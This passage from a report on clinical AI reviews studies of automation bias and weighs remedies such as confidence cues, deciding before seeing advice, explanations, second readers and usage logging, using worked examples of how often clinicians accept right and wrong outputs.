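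A hospital can reduce the risk by reporting results for groups, limiting who can see names, and writing down in advance when someone may look up an individual. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong role in governing the logs. They also suggest storing links to patients' data instead of copies, which limits how much a leak would expose. However, a careful department's average can hide one clinician who accepts every AI suggestion. A reasonable compromise is to show clinicians their own results privately and involve a manager only if a review finds a risk to patients.

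Hospitals also need data held by vendors, who can't always supply it, as in the Davis scribe pilot. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to state in the contract who is responsible for monitoring and to arrange for vendors to tell them about model updates. The audit rights they recommend concern how a vendor uses patient data, so a hospital that wants records of clicks, edits and viewing times should ask for them separately and ask how long the vendor keeps them.

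A hospital can collect some usage data itself, without changing the model, by recording requests and answers as they pass between its systems and the model. Vendors may object that competitors could use these records to copy their products, and Noori and colleagues suggest agreements that forbid such copying. The records contain only what the model received and returned. To learn whether a doctor opened an answer and how long it stayed open, the hospital also needs data from the software that displayed it.

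## What helps clinicians reject wrong advice and keep right advice?

A good remedy for automation bias lowers the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept without lowering the share of right outputs they accept. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and a hospital warns its staff so strongly about automation bias that their acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs both fall by ten percentage points. For every 1,000 outputs, they reject 10 more wrong ones and 90 more right ones. The warning reduces automation bias but probably leaves patients worse off.

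Few remedies have been tested for whether they help clinicians both reject wrong advice and keep right advice. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly presented remedies as recommendations or design principles and did not pool evidence on whether they work.

### Accuracy and confidence cues

The most direct evidence from physicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues. In their earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores. In the new one, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. A randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, and an accuracy rating with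 a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models rated each recommendation, and the physicians saw the average. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That figure combines all six cases, so it does not show how scores changed on the three error-free ones. If those scores stayed the same, the cues raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. But the combined figure would be about the same if the cues raised scores on the flawed cases by 20 points and lowered them by 5 on the others, which could happen if a yellow light made physicians doubt good advice. The trial also can't show which cue helped, because physicians received both together.

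The traffic light's accuracy depends on the models that produce it. Another model may easily spot an error that a researcher planted, but it may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. A green light could then appear beside a wrong diagnosis and make a physician more likely to accept it.

Misleading cues had this effect in an experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The 272 participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they guessed from short profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40 profiles. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that the case-by-case cues signaled doubt about four of them and misplaced confidence in the other four. In the table, an odds figure of 2 means twice the odds among participants who saw only the prediction.

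| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, doubtful cases | Odds of following wrong advice, confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "correct 80% of the time" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
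| Prediction and accuracy on similar profiles | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their guesses. Only the two groups given information about the particular case did significantly better than people without AI, by one or two guesses out of 40. These groups followed more of the right advice, but their acceptance of wrong advice did not clearly change overall, because the misleading cues offset the useful ones. A cue that flagged three-quarters of a tool's errors would probably help more, and one that flagged a quarter could do harm.

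In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), members of the same team apply these results to physicians and describe showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data give little support for this. In those cases, participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar profiles had almost twice the odds of following the wrong advice as participants who saw only the prediction. They did slightly better than participants who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

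Hospitals could still reasonably show clinicians how accurate the AI has been on similar cases. A nurse could learn that only 10 of the last 100 sepsis alerts for dialysis patients were correct. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, 2023), telling people how an AI behaves on particular kinds of case improved their accuracy in two of three nonmedical tasks, partly because they relied on it more where it was accurate. A hospital would need enough reviewed cases of each kind to calculate such figures, and it would have to update the figures whenever the model changed.

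### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking clinicians to decide before seeing the AI's advice should protect their independent judgement, but it may also make them keep more of their own mistakes. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first among 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted their answers and the case into the system, and then revised or kept their answers. In both groups, the system could compare the physician's analysis with the AI's and criticize each diagnosis.

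| Result | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Score before seeing AI | – | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The three-point difference in the final score could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

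Deciding first took 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. For a doctor who sees 20 such patients a day, that would add about half an hour.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, and GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so their trial mainly tested whether physicians accept good advice. It is therefore weak evidence against the idea that deciding before seeing the advice protects physicians from bad advice. In the alien prescription experiment described earlier, people who answered first followed fewer wrong recommendations. Both results would make sense if deciding first made people less likely to follow any advice, good or bad.

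Physicians who answered before using AI improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. No comparison group revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the software complete its analysis before receiving the clinician's, and keep each hidden until both are ready.

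*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also varied whether physicians saw the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Final accuracy was similar in both orders, but the researchers recommend that physicians decide first, because more of them were "deferential" when they saw the AI's advice first. Physicians counted as deferential if they gave no correct answers when the AI was wrong.

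This measure partly reflects diagnostic ability. Without AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for only 11.5% of photographs, and each saw only two or three wrong predictions. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of physicians who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who received written explanations, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to about four people.

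### Explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when an AI has reasoned badly. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Each then saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, and half of the clinicians also saw images that explained the predictions.

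| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by about two points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit. The explanations gave clinicians good reason to reject the biased advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians who knew little about how such models fail may not have understood what the highlighted area meant.

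Later studies suggest that a more readable explanation can persuade people more without better helping them spot the AI's errors. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. When the AI was right, its advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with an explanation written by a language model and by 8.6 points with only its prediction and confidence. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points with the written explanation and by 14.6 points without it.

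The written explanations still raised average accuracy because the AI was right 83% of the time. At these rates, they would stop helping if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked and miss that they made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

Among the physicians, written explanations improved accuracy by 17.7 points and the plain prediction by about 26 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. But physicians who are right about 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers to lose, so this is weak evidence that they can recognize bad advice. In the CORA study, where physicians had many more correct answers to lose, a citation that seemed supportive made them more likely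 to abandon a correct answer.

Research on other tasks also gives little evidence that explanations help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations about the individual patient seemed to help more than general descriptions of the model, though only two studies compared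 them.

### Required reasons and training

A hospital could ask clinicians for a reason before they accept an output, as many systems do before an override. This would make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal, and might make clinicians look at the patient's record. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several kinds of decision support, suggests that reflective questions lead people to think more critically about an AI's advice. None of the trials described here tested this requirement with clinicians, so the case for it rests mainly on argument.

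The time spent entering reasons is easier to estimate. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 outputs, clinicians accept 890, and entering a reason for each acceptance takes 20 seconds. That adds up to about five hours. If entering reasons prevents ten wrong acceptances, clinicians spend half an hour for each one prevented, which is reasonable for a chemotherapy dose but excessive for a routine reminder.

Clinicians may also learn to type anything that closes the box, as clinicians in Riyadh did when asked for override reasons. A specific question, such as "Which finding makes infection more likely than heart failure?", is harder to answer without looking. But clinicians can look and still be misled, as some were in the CORA study.

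General AI training did not eliminate the effect of planted errors in the earlier Qazi trial, and Jackson and colleagues found that more knowledge of AI either had no effect on clinicians' performance or was associated with worse performance. Training in one tool's typical mistakes seems more promising, because clinicians learn where to look. For example, a session on an AI scribe could show clinicians ten real drafts in which the software attributed a relative's illness to the patient.

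Feedback on clinicians' own decisions might also help, but none of the 45 studies tested it. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study received feedback after each case and still accepted many wrong recommendations. Penda introduced its peer ranking alongside other changes, so the ranking's effect is unclear.

### Changes to the work itself

Workflow changes could help clinicians who already know that AI makes mistakes but have no time to look for them. The evidence for most of these changes is indirect.

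Primary care clinicians in and around New York were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more of them. Removing useless reminders might therefore lead clinicians to accept right ones more often, but the finding does not show that they would reject the remaining wrong ones more often.

Software could also hide the outputs most likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this with emergency department records from two US hospitals in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. A second model predicted which outputs were unreliable and withheld them. When the main model was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who received the remaining predictions did better than those without AI.

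However, the clinicians were simulated and followed fixed rules, such as accepting every warning about an older patient and never accepting a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. Real clinicians might take a missing output as a sign that the patient is well, which would replace commission errors with omission errors. A message such as "no reliable estimate for this patient" could reduce that risk.

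Giving advice earlier in the visit, as Penda did, is clearly sensible, but Penda did not test the timing separately.

**Protected time for review.** *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough time, authority, information and independence to challenge it. The argument is persuasive, but the paper does not test it. The earlier experiments on time pressure had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues also describe a study in which time limits worsened clinicians' unaided diagnoses, but clinicians with AI did as well as those who had no time limit. A short-staffed department may therefore benefit more from an accurate tool than a quiet department would.

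**A second reader for high-risk cases.** A second reader helps only if the hospital has a good way of settling disagreements. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and each of two clinicians independently accepts 95% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. If either can veto an output, the results for 1,000 outputs are:

| Outputs accepted | One reader | Two readers, either can veto |
|---|---|---|
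| Wrong | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Right | 855 of 900 | 812 of 900 |

The second reader prevents 25 wrong acceptances but adds 43 rejections of right advice. This may be worthwhile if the advice is to operate, but not if it is to give a safe and effective drug. A discussion or a third opinion could recover some of the right advice. The benefit would shrink if the second reader saw the AI's output and the first reader's decision, because the two judgements would not be independent.

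Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second opinion when the AI has greatly changed a clinician's initial assessment. This would use the second reader's time well, but it would miss cases where the clinician and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

**Removing one-click acceptance** is also supported only by argument. It adds work every time the output is right, and clinicians can quickly start making the extra click out of habit. A hospital could require extra effort only where a mistake would be dangerous, for example by leaving the dose blank in a drafted note so that the doctor has to enter it. A trial would need to test whether doctors check the dose or copy it from elsewhere in the draft.

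### How general are the results?

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, only two of which took place in real clinical care. Thirty-six were about diagnosis, 29 used images or video, 12 used simulated AI, and only three used a language model. None were about reviewing a drafted note or message. The review leaves out recent trials and many small ones, because its search ended in May 2025 and it included only studies with at least 30 clinicians.

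Only 13 of the studies analyzed right and wrong advice separately. The others could show whether a remedy improved average performance, but not whether it helped clinicians reject wrong advice and keep right advice. Only one study followed clinicians' use of AI over time, which matters because clinicians who notice a new traffic light in an hour-long experiment may stop noticing it after six months.

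The results are therefore more useful for choosing a remedy to try than for predicting its effect. A hospital could introduce the remedy on some wards first and use a blind review to compare how often clinicians accept right and wrong outputs before and after.

### The case for changing AI output less

All these remedies assume that clinicians should keep the power to change any output. If a tool is accurate enough, however, their changes may do more harm than good. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that clinicians correct, and *r* the share of right outputs that they replace with a wrong answer. Clinicians improve on the tool only if:

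(1 − *q*) × *c* > *q* × *r*

Suppose clinicians change 2% of a tool's right outputs to wrong ones. If the tool is right 95% of the time, they introduce 19 errors per 1,000 outputs and must correct at least 38% of the tool's 50 errors to make up for them. If the tool is right 99% of the time, they introduce about 20 errors, and even correcting all 10 of the tool's errors would not make up for them.

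In some studies, including the CORA study, clinicians did not improve on the tool. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's prediction was right for about 79% of the photographs, but physicians who had seen it ranked the correct diagnosis first only about 33% of the time. GPT-4 alone also scored slightly higher than either group of physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, although the differences were not statistically significant.

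This is a strong argument for a narrow and well-tested task, such as the screening for diabetic eye disease mentioned earlier.

It is weaker for most clinical decisions. In these experiments, someone had already examined the patient and chosen which facts or images to give the AI. Everett and colleagues point out that written cases may also favor language models, which learn from similar texts. Xu and colleagues found that AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, but struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. Clinicians can also lower the number of right answers and still protect patients, if they correct mainly dangerous errors and introduce mainly harmless ones.

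A tool's accuracy can also fall after a hospital installs it. Suppose a laboratory changes a test, and a tool that was right 99% of the time is now right only 85% of the time. If clinicians wrongly change 2% of the right outputs, they would need to correct only slightly more than about 11% of the wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. A hospital that had stopped clinicians from changing outputs would lose this protection and would also have fewer overrides from which to detect the problem.
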